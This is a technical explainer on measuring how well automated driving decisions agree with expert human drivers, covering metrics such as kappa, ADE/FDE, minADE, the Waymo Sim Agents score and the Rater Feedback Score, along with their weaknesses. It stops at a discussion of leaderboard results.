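# Measuring whether AI driving decisions match those of expert human drivers

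## What it means for a driving system to agree with an expert

An automated driving system is the software, together with its cameras and other sensors, that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Many times a minute, it chooses a trajectory, which is the path it plans to drive over the next few seconds, given as positions at set times. Engineers often judge these choices by comparing them with what a skilled human did, or would have done, in the same situation, and turning the comparison into a score of decision agreement. Researchers use these scores to rank systems, and sometimes to support much broader claims about how well or how safely a system drives.

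Comparing a driving system's choices with those of human drivers is appealing mostly for practical reasons. Serious crashes are rare per mile, so waiting for enough of them to compare two versions of a system takes a long time, and people will get hurt in the meantime. A comparison with human choices needs only recordings, perhaps some labels, and a computer. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of ways to improve driving systems after their first round of training, describes tests on recorded data as inexpensive and reproducible.

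Another reason for a driving system to drive like a human is that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians predict each other largely from habit. A vehicle with strange habits is hard to predict even if it never breaks a rule. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving software by trial and error on simulated roads shared by copies of itself. They note that software rewarded only for arriving without a crash may well learn to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The version trained without human examples had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1% among replayed human traffic. Using half an hour of human driving as a guide during training reduced the rate to 0.7%.

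*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a report by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, offers a small real-world hint of the same thing. In three actual or simulated events, a pedestrian or cyclist struck a Waymo vehicle at low speed just after it had slowed and stopped in a way the other person may not have expected. Most people would consider stopping the safe choice.

### One scene, several questions

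Suppose an automated car is driving on a two-way street with one lane in each direction, where traffic keeps to the right. A delivery van has stopped ahead in the car's lane with its hazard lights on. A cyclist is coming up behind the automated car, and another car is approaching in the opposite lane. What would an expert driver do?

A driving decision can be described as a manoeuvre, such as stopping behind a van, slowing down to let an oncoming car through, or nudging left to go round the van now. *CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenes with rare obstacles in the road, represents each decision as a speed choice (keep speed, slow down, yield, creep or stop) paired with a steering choice (keep lane, nudge left or right, change lane left or right). The pair covers only the immediate response, so "slow down, keep lane" can be correct for a car still well short of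 the van, even if the car will be going round it ten seconds later.

Agreement can also be judged by trajectory. Two drivers may both nudge left to pass the van, one leaving half a metre from its mirror and the other a metre and a half, which puts the second driver's wheels well over the centre line. A list of manoeuvres would treat these as the same decision, even though the second driver leaves less room for an oncoming car.

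Agreement also depends on timing. A driver who brakes early and gently ends up in the same place as one who brakes hard two seconds later, but the late braking is riskier for a cyclist behind. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo collection of difficult recorded scenes, raters grade reaction time separately from safety and legality. A system can match the expert's manoeuvre but not the path or timing, so agreement is easier to reach when the comparison is less detailed.

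### Four stand-ins for the expert

Researchers can't have a panel of experts ride along on every test, so they use substitutes. The four common ones involve quite different people.

The cheapest source of expert decisions is recorded driving. The tester measures how far the system's trajectory lies from the one a human drove, usually as a displacement error in metres, so the "expert" is whoever was at the wheel. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, draws on real drives by people whom Song, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DriveCritic* as trained operators. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* presents data from 60 cars in 30 German cities, where the experts are driving instructors with at least 10,000 hours of teaching experience and learner drivers serve as the comparison. Yaak treats the instructors' driving as free of mistakes and optimal, which makes the data easier to label, though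 instructors surely fall a little short of that standard.

Other recordings fit the word "expert" even less well. *DriveAction* (2025) takes its labels from the driving of ordinary users, after manual checks removed accidental inputs, abrupt stops for no reason and illegal moves such as crossing solid lane markings. The labels therefore reflect ordinary driving with the obvious errors removed. Xu and colleagues' collection mixes manual and autonomous driving, so in some scenes a system that matches the recorded path is agreeing with another machine.

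A second stand-in is human judgement of several options. Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to score three possible trajectories per scene from 0 to 10, and their Rater Feedback Score reflects how close a system comes to the highly rated ones. Song and colleagues used a simpler task, asking which of two trajectories is better. Such comparisons can test automatic scoring methods as well as driving systems. *DriveJudge* (2026) measures the share of pairs in which a scoring method gives the higher score to the trajectory people preferred.

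The judges here need not be professional drivers. For the test portion of Song and colleagues' data, the expert was the paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience in autonomous driving. Using one person keeps the labels consistent, but someone who studies driving systems isn't necessarily a good driver. The labels also depend on the instructions raters receive, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) caution about preference labels in general in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Raters told to care about progress will mark down a car that sits behind the van for half a minute, while raters told to care about the cyclist may not mark it down.

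Some researchers list every decision they regard as right, called the acceptable set, rather than choosing a single best one. Three reviewers drew up the lists for Tang and colleagues' scenes, and a system gets credit if its pair of choices is on the list for that scene. With the oncoming car close, the list for the van scene might include "slow down, keep lane", "yield, keep lane" and "stop, keep lane", but not "keep speed, nudge left". Driving examiners take a similar approach. The British government's guidance for examiners, *Car driving test*, tells them to evaluate a candidate's ability to drive by identifying mistakes, so two candidates can handle the van differently and both do well.

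The last stand-in is a reference driver model, a formula or simulation of how a careful, competent driver would respond. It might give the moment at which such a driver would start braking for the van, and how hard. No human looks at the scene, so the expertise comes from whoever built the model. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists ten qualities of such a driver, including anticipation, patience and "roadmanship", each of which has to be turned into a number. Driver models are also used to control the surrounding traffic in simulated tests, as *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes. Variability is useful there because real drivers vary, but a model that accurately reproduces how people drive would be a poor reference for how a careful person should drive.

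### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Whatever the stand-in, it matters a great deal whether the system has to live with its choices.

In an open-loop test, the system receives a recorded scene and proposes a decision, but the proposal does not affect what happens next. Suppose the recorded driver waited behind a van and the system proposes to pull out. The tester notes the mismatch, but in the next moment of the recording the car is still behind the van, and the system starts again from there. The test cannot show whether an oncoming driver would have braked, or whether the system could have recovered from any trouble that followed.

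In a closed-loop test, the system drives in simulation or on a road, and each decision affects what happens next. If it pulls out too early, it is now in the wrong lane facing another car and has to make its next decision from that position. According to Guan and colleagues, an open-loop test covers situations the expert got into, while a closed-loop test covers those the system gets itself into. Small errors can build up in a closed-loop test but not in an open-loop one. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators and not as final evidence of driving quality. However, Song and colleagues note that closed-loop simulation takes a lot of computing, is hard to scale to diverse situations, and doesn't fully match real roads.

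Many tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. In the first version of NAVSIM, the system plans once, and a simulator plays the plan forward for a few seconds while the other traffic moves as recorded. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classifies this as open-loop because the system gets no feedback. In the replay test of Cornelisse and colleagues, the software controls one car for the whole scenario and has to deal with the results of its own movements, but no other road user reacts to it. Because a replayed car can hit it from behind, the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately. For any result described as "closed-loop", it's worth checking which road users could react to the system.

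### How much agreement is luck

When decisions come as categories, agreement can be scored as the share of scenes in which the two labels match. This score, called raw agreement, can be badly misleading because most driving is uneventful.

Suppose two people label scenes "proceed" or "stop" without looking at the road, and each independently picks "proceed" at random 90% of the time. Both say "proceed" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of scenes and both say "stop" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance alone.

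Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what chance alone would produce, given how often each person uses each label. Here it is 0.82, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means the two agree less often than expected by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, a statistics paper, describes kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed.

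If a labeller answers "proceed" in 90% of scenes, a driving system that always answers "proceed" will match the labeller in 90% of all scenes. The agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is 0. That seems about right, because the system would proceed even with a van in its way.

Kappa also depends on the definition of chance, and *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, sets out several. If chance means tossing a fair coin, the expected agreement for two labels is 0.5, and the two die-rollers above score (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64 instead of 0. Cohen's version uses each person's own label frequencies, which suits driving better because the labels are so lopsided.

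Kappa also depends on the mix of scenes. Two labellers who agree in 90% of scenes have a kappa of 0.8 if both use the two labels equally often, but only about 0.44 if both say "proceed" nine times out of ten. A kappa from quiet motorway driving is therefore not directly comparable with one from a collection of rare hazards. The basic formula also treats all disagreements as equally serious, so mixing up "yield" and "stop" counts as much as mixing up "keep speed" and "stop" unless the researcher adds weights.

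Acceptable sets also allow a system to agree with experts by chance. Tang and colleagues list five speed choices and five steering choices, which makes 25 pairs. If five of those pairs are acceptable in a scene, a system that picks pairs at random will be right a fifth of the time.

### Three claims behind one score

People may use a high agreement score, even one corrected for chance, to claim that a driving system resembles experts, that it decides well, or that it is safe. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence.

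Resemblance is the claim closest to what agreement scores measure, but supporting it still requires a score designed to test it. In Cornelisse and colleagues' replay test, the software trained without human data completed 96.7% of its trips without colliding or leaving the road, and the version guided by half an hour of human driving completed 96.8%. These rates are almost identical, and the researchers needed a separate comparison with the statistics of recorded human driving to examine how human the behaviour was.

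Resemblance to an expert shows that a system decides well only if the expert was right and a system that did something else was wrong. Either assumption can fail. If the recorded driver squeezed past a van in front of an oncoming car, a system that copies the driver perfectly makes a bad decision, and one that waits loses points for a better decision. Good decisions also involve qualities that crash reports don't capture. The experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated vehicles to follow the rules, drive in a courteous and non-threatening way, and behave like a predictable "good driver". *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) examined the perspective of other drivers. Some participants found the automated vehicles aggressive or hard to read, and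 none reported that their own driving was completely unaffected by how other vehicles behaved.

Safety is the largest claim someone could make from an agreement score, and the one the score supports least. Tang and colleagues warn that accuracy on their benchmark is not a measure of closed-loop driving safety. Suppose two systems each agree with the experts in 990 of 1,000 scenes like the one with the van. In its ten disagreements, the first system waits behind the van when the experts would have gone round, which delays its passengers by a few minutes. In its ten, the second pulls out in front of the oncoming car and may kill someone. Both systems score 99%. To tell them apart, a tester has to look at the disagreements, find out what would have happened next, and estimate how often such scenes come up on real roads.

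## Comparing the system with what a recorded driver did

A recorded drive includes the car's position several times a second, so a tester can compare it with the system's plan point by point.

Two distances are standard. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean gap between plan and recording, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the gap at the last step. With planned positions (x̂, ŷ), recorded positions (x, y) and T time steps, *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) and most other papers define them like this:

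d_t = √((x̂_t − x_t)² + (ŷ_t − y_t)²)

ADE = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T) / T

FDE = d_T

If a plan is off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.5 metres at four successive steps, its ADE is 1.0 m and its FDE is 2.5 m. Errors tend to grow the further ahead a plan goes, so an ADE over three seconds isn't comparable with one over five. Both measures are still commonly used. *SimWAM* (2026), which presents a driving model, reports ADE on Waymo's collection of difficult scenes and both measures on another large set of real drives.

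A displacement error doesn't distinguish between taking the wrong path and taking the right path at the wrong time. A car three metres ahead of the recorded one in its own lane has the same error as a car three metres to the left, facing oncoming traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore split the distance into two parts. Their software trained without human data was 2.39 m off sideways but 13.33 m off along the direction of travel, because it took roughly the human route but drove much too fast. Training with half an hour of human driving data reduced these errors to 1.27 m and 5.56 m.

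### The other side of the obstacle

Suppose a mattress is lying in the middle of a wide one-way street, with room to pass on both sides. The recorded driver steers left, and the center of the car passes 2 m to the left of the mattress's center. One system plans to pass 2 m to the right, so its error at the mattress, measured as distance from the recorded path, is 4 m. Another system plans to drive straight over the mattress, and its error there is only 2 m.

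The safe plan mirrors the recorded path, so its error is twice that of the plan that crashes all the way along the swerve, and its ADE is double as well. If all three cars are back in the middle of the street at the last step, both plans have an FDE of zero, so FDE can't distinguish them either.

Recording more drivers doesn't fix this. If half of them go left and half go right, their average position is the mattress. Many planners learn by minimising the squared distance to recorded drives, which here favours hitting the mattress. Going straight gives a squared error of 2² = 4 every time, while going left gives 0 half the time and 4² = 16 the other half, for an average of 8. *RoCUS* (2020), a method for studying how robot controllers behave, avoided squared error for one of its own controllers because minimising it would have steered the robot head-on into obstacles.

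Plain distance, which ADE uses, is a little better. If drivers split evenly between left and right, all three plans have an average error of 2 m at the mattress, so crashing scores the same as passing safely. If 60% of drivers go left, going left scores best at 1.6 m, but hitting the mattress (2 m) still scores better than passing safely on the right (2.4 m).

On an empty road with one sensible path, a large difference between the system's plan and what the recorded driver did probably means the plan is bad. The comparison is least reliable in scenes with several good options, which are often the scenes a tester cares about. It also assumes that the recorded driver acted sensibly, and annotators don't always think so.

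### The best of several guesses

Many models produce several candidate trajectories instead of one. To compare them with models that produce only one, researchers often use minADE, which scores the closest candidate and ignores the rest:

minADE = the smallest of ADE_1, ADE_2, …, ADE_K

where K is the number of candidates. This removes the penalty for including the right-hand pass, as long as the left-hand one is also on the list. It also removes the penalty for including the crash.

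Two imaginary systems approach the mattress. The first gives equal probability to going left and going right, and the second puts most of its probability on driving straight ahead.

| System | Left | Straight | Right | Best candidate's error | Probability-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the mattress | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 m | 2.0 m |
| Usually hits the mattress | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0 m | 1.8 m |

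The best-candidate score counts only the prediction closest to the recording, so two models that each include one perfect prediction get the same score, however poor their other predictions are. But a car can follow only one plan, and nobody knows at the time which one will be closest. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* therefore averages the error over 20 predictions, arguing that the minimum rewards "lucky" samples. The minimum error also tends to fall as a model makes more predictions. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) notes that benchmarks cap the number of candidates and that several researchers have questioned the whole approach.

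*Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020) also reports an error weighted by the model's own probabilities, as in the last column. This weighting penalises careless guesses, but in the mattress example it gives the better score to the system that usually crashes, because the guesses are compared with a single recorded answer.

minADE makes more sense for predicting other people's movements. A car should be ready for a pedestrian to go either way, so it is useful to have the true path somewhere on the list. For the car's own plan, the candidate that matters is the one it would actually drive.

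### The planners without cameras

Two papers in 2023 showed that a low displacement error could mean little. Both used nuScenes, then the usual test for systems that plan directly from camera images. It contains about a thousand recorded scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built AD-MLP, a small neural network whose only input was 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It used no cameras or other outward-looking sensors. Its average error over the next three seconds was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based system.

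Past positions alone gave an error of 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, adding speed to 0.35 m, and adding the command to 0.29 m. The command revealed part of the answer, because the researchers derived it from where the recorded car went in the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues' AD-MLP, which they called an "impractical toy", collided slightly more often than VAD, in 0.19% of cases against 0.14%, but the difference was two or three samples out of 4,819.

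Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past positions came from a human driver, so a planner that used them was relying partly on human driving. They removed the past positions but kept the command and the car's current motion, which the field calls "ego status". They also scored every system with the same code and added a measure of how often a planned path runs into the edge of the road.

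| Planner | Uses cameras | Planner receives the car's own motion | Average error | Plans that hit the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.93% |

Removing data about the car's own motion more than doubled the error of both camera-based systems. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect any objects, but its error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they gave it a speed of zero for the car, its error rose to 6.16 m.

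The planners scored well mostly because of the roads in the dataset. Li and colleagues count 73.9% of nuScenes as driving straight ahead, and over three seconds a car going straight will usually keep going straight. The planners had learned to continue the car's current motion, which usually matched what the recorded driver did.

The planners rank differently in the road-edge column. UniAD has the worst error of the three learned planners that receive the car's motion, but it leaves the road least often. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a simple planner to recognise the map around it. Its error relative to the recorded drivers rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, while its road-edge rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%. The new measure also has a flaw, because a planner that barely moves does very well on it.

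Comparing published errors is also risky. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) found that VAD's published code computes them differently from UniAD's. Zhai and colleagues' table lists UniAD's error as 1.03 m, based on figures from the VAD paper. Li and colleagues ran the released version of UniAD through their shared code and got 0.66 m. That difference is larger than most of the improvements researchers were reporting.

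Later benchmarks changed the scenes and the scoring. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), NAVSIM excludes scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed, and replaces displacement error with a short simulation that scores rule-following, progress and comfort. AD-MLP also failed on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with a smaller share of straight driving. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) still reports displacement error on nuScenes as a main result, but it also alters the speed reading to test how heavily each planner relies on it.

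Knowing its own speed can help a planner, depending on how the planner is trained. In *DriveMLP* (2026), adding the car's own motion as an input lowered the simulated driving score of a planner trained to copy recordings, from 61.25 to 54.76. For a planner trained by trial and error in simulation, it raised the score from 78.79 to 90.38. Copying uneventful drives seems to teach a planner to use this input as a shortcut.

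### Matching the manoeuvre

Another option is to check whether the system chose the same manoeuvre as the driver, rather than how many metres apart their paths were. *DriveAction*, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, does this with 16,185 questions about 2,610 scenes in 148 cities. Some questions test whether a model can interpret the scene, such as whether a sign applies to its lane. Others have the model choose what the car should do, with options such as changing lane left, changing lane right, or stopping.

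If the driver passed the mattress on the left, this would still mark passing on the right as wrong. But it would also mark driving straight into the mattress as wrong, so the crash would no longer score better than the safe alternative.

The labels record what drivers did at the time, which Li Auto argues captures their intentions better than labels added later. The drivers were internal test users of mass-produced cars, and reviewers decided which of their choices to keep by filtering out obvious mistakes. The labels are therefore a decent standard for acceptable driving but a weak one for expert driving.

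Li Auto's filter excluded bad examples instead of correcting them, so scenes where drivers often make mistakes are more likely to be missing from the test, and those may be the most useful scenes. The filter also doesn't remove examples where the driver missed an opportunity. A driver who stays behind a slow lorry for a kilometre has done nothing erroneous, unreasonable or illegal, so the example stays in the test and a system that safely overtakes is marked wrong.

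Li Auto tested twelve vision-language models, all since superseded. They chose the labelled action between 86.3% and 93.6% of the time when given the correct answers to the earlier questions about the scene as hints. OpenAI's o1 did best. Without the hints, the models chose the labelled action between 80.6% and 85.7% of the time.

I would be wary of the higher figures, because the hints can come close to giving away the answer.

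In one scene, roadworks close the lane ahead and the correct answer is to move into the right lane. According to the hint, that lane is clear and has safe space for a lane change. The lower figures come from prompts without hints, but Li Auto says every prompt includes three camera frames, so the models still had a view of the road.

The average also combines very different results. On action questions about moving obstacles, every model scored at least 97.8%. Scores ranged from 54.8% to 71.1% on questions about efficiency, such as whether to overtake, and from 52.5% to 88.0% on questions about traffic lights. Li Auto suggests that the models prioritize avoiding collisions over saving time. Good drivers also have much more room to differ about whether to overtake a slow car than about how to respond to a traffic light, so many of the efficiency disagreements may not be errors.

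### Likeness over many drives

Both methods above compare one plan with one recording. A third approach tests whether the system behaves like human drivers in general, even if it differs from the recorded driver on a particular trip.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version, a Waymo benchmark for simulated traffic. A model receives about one second of a real scene, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, controlling all the road users, whose behaviour can differ each time. The score depends on how likely the recorded behaviour would be if the 32 simulations represented the full range of possibilities.

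The calculation uses nine measurements, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For each road user, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into a histogram. If 30% of the simulated speeds fall in the same narrow range as the recorded speed at some moment, that moment gets a likelihood of 0.3. The program averages the logarithms of these likelihoods over time, converts the result back to a likelihood, and takes a weighted average of the likelihoods for the nine measurements. Collisions and leaving the road count double in the original version.

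This handles the mattress case rather well. A model that goes left in half its runs and right in the other half will have about the right speeds, distances and number of collisions, whichever way the recorded driver went. A model that drives straight ahead will crash in all 32 runs when the recorded driver didn't, so its collision score will be close to zero. Montali and colleagues left ADE out of the score because there are usually several realistic things to do. Their results support this. The winning entry in 2023 had an ADE of 3.86 m, much worse than the 2.13 m of a lower-ranked entry.

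Replaying the actual recording 32 times scores 0.722 rather than 1 because the histogram pools all eight seconds. For example, if a car stands still for four seconds and then drives at a steady 10 m/s for four, a perfect replay puts half of its speeds in each of two histogram ranges, so every moment gets a likelihood of 0.5. Scores also shift between versions of the benchmark. Holding a constant speed and heading scored 0.287 in the 2023 paper, but *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists it at 0.3985 in a comparison based on the 2025 leaderboard.

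Pooling also discards timing. A car that waits four seconds at a red light and then drives off has the same speed histogram as one that drives through the red light and then stops for four seconds. The other measurements may catch the difference, and the 2025 version added one for traffic-light violations (*RLFTSim*, 2026). The official score also covers only selected road users. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds separate checks for abnormal behaviour among everything that moves.

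Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, also tested what the single score fails to show. In the version examined, collisions and leaving the road make up half the score, which records only whether each happened in a given run. Adding one collision to each of the 32 runs cut the score of a perfect replay from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of a single run barely changed the original score.

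The recordings contain errors too. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3% left the road. Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling mistakes, since the data come from ordinary driving. A model scores better if it reproduces these errors. To see how much this matters, Cornelisse deleted every collision and road departure from the recorded trajectories. The resulting imaginary driver scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

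There is a case for having simulated traffic crash as often as recorded drivers did. Montali and colleagues point out that distracted drivers exist, and a test world where nobody ever makes a mistake would be too easy. The argument works only if the recorded crashes are real, and it doesn't apply to the automated car itself, which nobody wants to crash as often as human drivers do.

In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the most human-like software caused more collisions and completed fewer trips than a less human-like version. The most human-like software, trained purely on recorded driving, scored 0.755 for realism, while the other, which learned mostly by trial and error with half an hour of human data, scored 0.725. Among replayed human traffic, the first caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes even with 52 days of training data, more than twice the second's rate. It completed only 65.4%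 of its trips, while the second completed nearly all of them. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend scoring safety separately, with collisions and leaving the road as hard limits, and using similarity to human driving to compare how systems drive when nothing goes wrong.

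## Scoring against trajectories that experts have rated

A recording shows only one way to drive through each scene, and nobody has checked that it was a good one. Waymo designed the Rater Feedback Score (RFS) to address both problems. It gives a system credit for planning a trajectory close to any that raters scored highly. If raters gave high marks to passing a mattress in the road on the left and to passing it on the right, a system would get credit for either.

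The score is part of WOD-E2E, a set of 4,021 recorded 20-second scenes. Xu and colleagues chose unusual scenes from Waymo's driving logs, such as construction zones, animals or furniture on the road, cyclists losing control, and emergency vehicles blocking the way. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, automatic rules selected 6,888 miles and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for the public competition, gives the figure as below 0.003%, which appears to have an extra zero.

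A system receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a command to go left, right or straight, and must return 20 positions covering the next five seconds. Waymo derives the command from where the car went over the next ten seconds, so the command reveals a little of the answer, as it did in nuScenes. The leak seems minor here, since *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that ranked first in the 2025 competition, reports that the model did marginally better without the command.

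### How raters mark a scene

Raters first watch the whole scene and choose a critical frame, where the test starts. It should be the earliest frame in which the problem is visible in the camera images, but the vehicle should also have already started to respond, for example by braking. Xu and colleagues include the second requirement to avoid bias from the car's earlier motion, though it has a drawback discussed below.

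Next, a machine-learning model generates up to 64 trajectories from that frame. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and samples a varied set of usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three of these. At least one has to be good driving, and the other two should do something different and may be worse. Raters don't draw trajectories themselves, so the test leaves out the best response to a falling scooter if it isn't among the sampled candidates.

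Each of the three trajectories starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. The deductions add up, and raters can take off more when a trajectory has several faults.

This scoring scheme penalizes crashes surprisingly lightly. A safety fault loses 2 points, whether it is a collision, a near miss or another unsafe condition. If the rules are applied literally, a trajectory that hits someone but is otherwise legal, prompt and efficient scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and drives too slowly. Raters probably don't apply them that way, and most collisions would involve a second fault anyway. Still, all five standard deductions together leave 2 points, so any lower score depends on the rater's discretion. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory,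 but a trajectory with one safety fault and one legal fault also scores 6.

Neither the competition page nor Xu and colleagues' paper and its supplement give any figures on agreement between raters, although the score depends entirely on their judgement. A single minor deduction is worth a whole point, while the best systems are a few hundredths of a point apart. Random differences between raters will partly cancel out over the 1,505 test scenes, but a habit that the raters share, such as a dislike of hard braking, will not.

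### From marks to a score

Waymo's program scores a plan by where the car would be after three seconds and after five. At both times, it draws a rectangle, called a trust region, around the car's position on each rated trajectory. A plan inside the rectangle gets the full score the rater gave that trajectory.

The rectangle is four times as long as it is wide, and its size depends on the speed v at which the rated trajectory starts:

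scale(v) = 0.5 below 1.4 m/s

scale(v) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6 from 1.4 to 11 m/s

scale(v) = 1 from 11 m/s upwards

This gives the following limits, measured from the rated trajectory in each direction.

| Starting speed | Sideways, 3 s | Along the road, 3 s | Sideways, 5 s | Along the road, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 0.9 m | 3.6 m |
| 6.2 m/s | 0.75 m | 3.0 m | 1.35 m | 5.4 m |
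| 11 m/s or more | 1.0 m | 4.0 m | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

Outside the rectangle, the mark shrinks quickly. Let e be the plan's error divided by the limit, worked out separately for the sideways and along-the-road directions, taking whichever is larger. If the rater gave the trajectory a mark of s, then:

score = s × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

A plan at the edge of the rectangle, where e is 1, gets the full score, and a plan at twice the limit gets a tenth of it. The program scores the plan against all three rated trajectories, takes the best result at each of the two moments, averages the two, and raises the average to 4 if it is lower.

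Suppose the car is travelling at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) and a system's plan is compared with only one rated trajectory, which has a mark of 10. The system plans the same path at a higher speed, so it is 6 m ahead of the rated trajectory after three seconds and 9 m ahead after five.

At 3 s: e = 6 / 4 = 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.16

At 5 s: e = 9 / 7.2 = 1.25, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.62

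RFS = (3.16 + 5.62) / 2 = 4.39

The result for the whole test is an average over 11 types of scene, with each type counting equally.

Published descriptions of the formula don't quite match. *NTR* (2026), which presents a driving model, applies the floor of 4 at each moment before averaging. That would make the 3.16 a 4 and the final score 4.81. The difference can be larger, as when a plan matches a top-rated trajectory for three seconds and then veers far away. That plan gets about 5 under Xu and colleagues' version and 7 under *NTR*'s. Both *NTR* and the competition page also use the closest rated trajectory instead of the one that gives the best score. Waymo scores every test entry itself, so the ranking is consistent whichever version its program uses, but anyone rebuilding the score from a written description could get different numbers.

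### What the score can't see

The most obvious gap is that the score depends on only two of a plan's 20 positions, the twelfth and the twentieth, which fall at three and five seconds. A car could clip the mattress at four seconds and be back on a good path by five. The program also looks for the best match separately at each moment, so a plan could match a trajectory to the left of the mattress at three seconds and one to the right of it at five.

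The rectangles are also long. Waymo explains the generous limit along the road by the difficulty of judging depth from camera images, which has little to do with how much room a car needs. If a car starting at 11 m/s has to stop for a pedestrian standing in the road, the raters might give 10 to a trajectory that stops 3 m short. A system that plans to brake more gently could be 2 m further on than the rated trajectory after three seconds and 6 m further on after five. Both errors are within the limits, so the system would also score 10, even though its plan would hit the pedestrian.

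It might help if one of the other two trajectories also hit the pedestrian and was given a mark of 2. If the system's plan were nearer to that trajectory, the closest-match version of the formula would give it a 2, but the best-match version would still give it a 10.

The lowest possible score is 4. Xu and colleagues show an example in which every rated trajectory turns left and the system turns right, and the system gets 4. A plan to drive into a wall would also get 4, as would a safe plan that the raters did not include. Rated trajectories with marks from 0 to 4 all become 4 as well. *GGDriver* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, accordingly gives the range of the score as 4 to 10.

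A mark of 10 falls to the floor of 4 when the error is only 1.4 times the limit, so if a plan is that far off at both moments, making it worse doesn't lower its score. According to the competition page, the floor applies only to plans outside every trust region. Read literally, this means a plan that follows a trajectory marked 2 would score 2, while a plan that resembles none of the rated trajectories would score 4.

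A floor this high inflates average scores. A system that got a perfect 10 in two-thirds of the scenes of each type and the floor score in the rest would average 8.0, the same as a system that scored 8 every time. The two would drive very differently, since the first would do something unrecognisable in a third of difficult situations, while the second might always be slightly too cautious.

The labelling causes two more problems because the test starts after the recorded vehicle has begun to respond. First, a system that sees the car's recent speed and acceleration can tell that the car is already braking. Continuing to brake is then a decent guess, even if the system hasn't noticed the hazard. The planners in Li and colleagues' nuScenes experiments learned to continue the car's motion in this way. Second, noticing hazards in time is a large part of what makes an expert driver good, and the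 test starts too late to measure all of this skill.

The rating software lets raters move back and forth through the scene and see how each candidate trajectory would fit with what other road users went on to do. Xu and colleagues consider this crucial for an informed judgement, and it surely helps raters spot collisions. But a driver who slows down for a child near the kerb doesn't know whether the child will step out. If the child stays on the pavement, a rater who knows that may call the braking needless and take off a point. As in any open-loop test, other road users also don't react to the candidate trajectory.

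### The leaderboard

Xu and colleagues tested whether RFS rises after changes that should improve a driving system. Their starting point, a simple driving model built on Google's Gemini, scored 7.14 on an internal test. Training it on the unusual scenes raised the score to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several plans instead of one raised it to 7.39. The scores rose in the order they expected, but the gains were small, and the experiment assumes that each change improved the driving.

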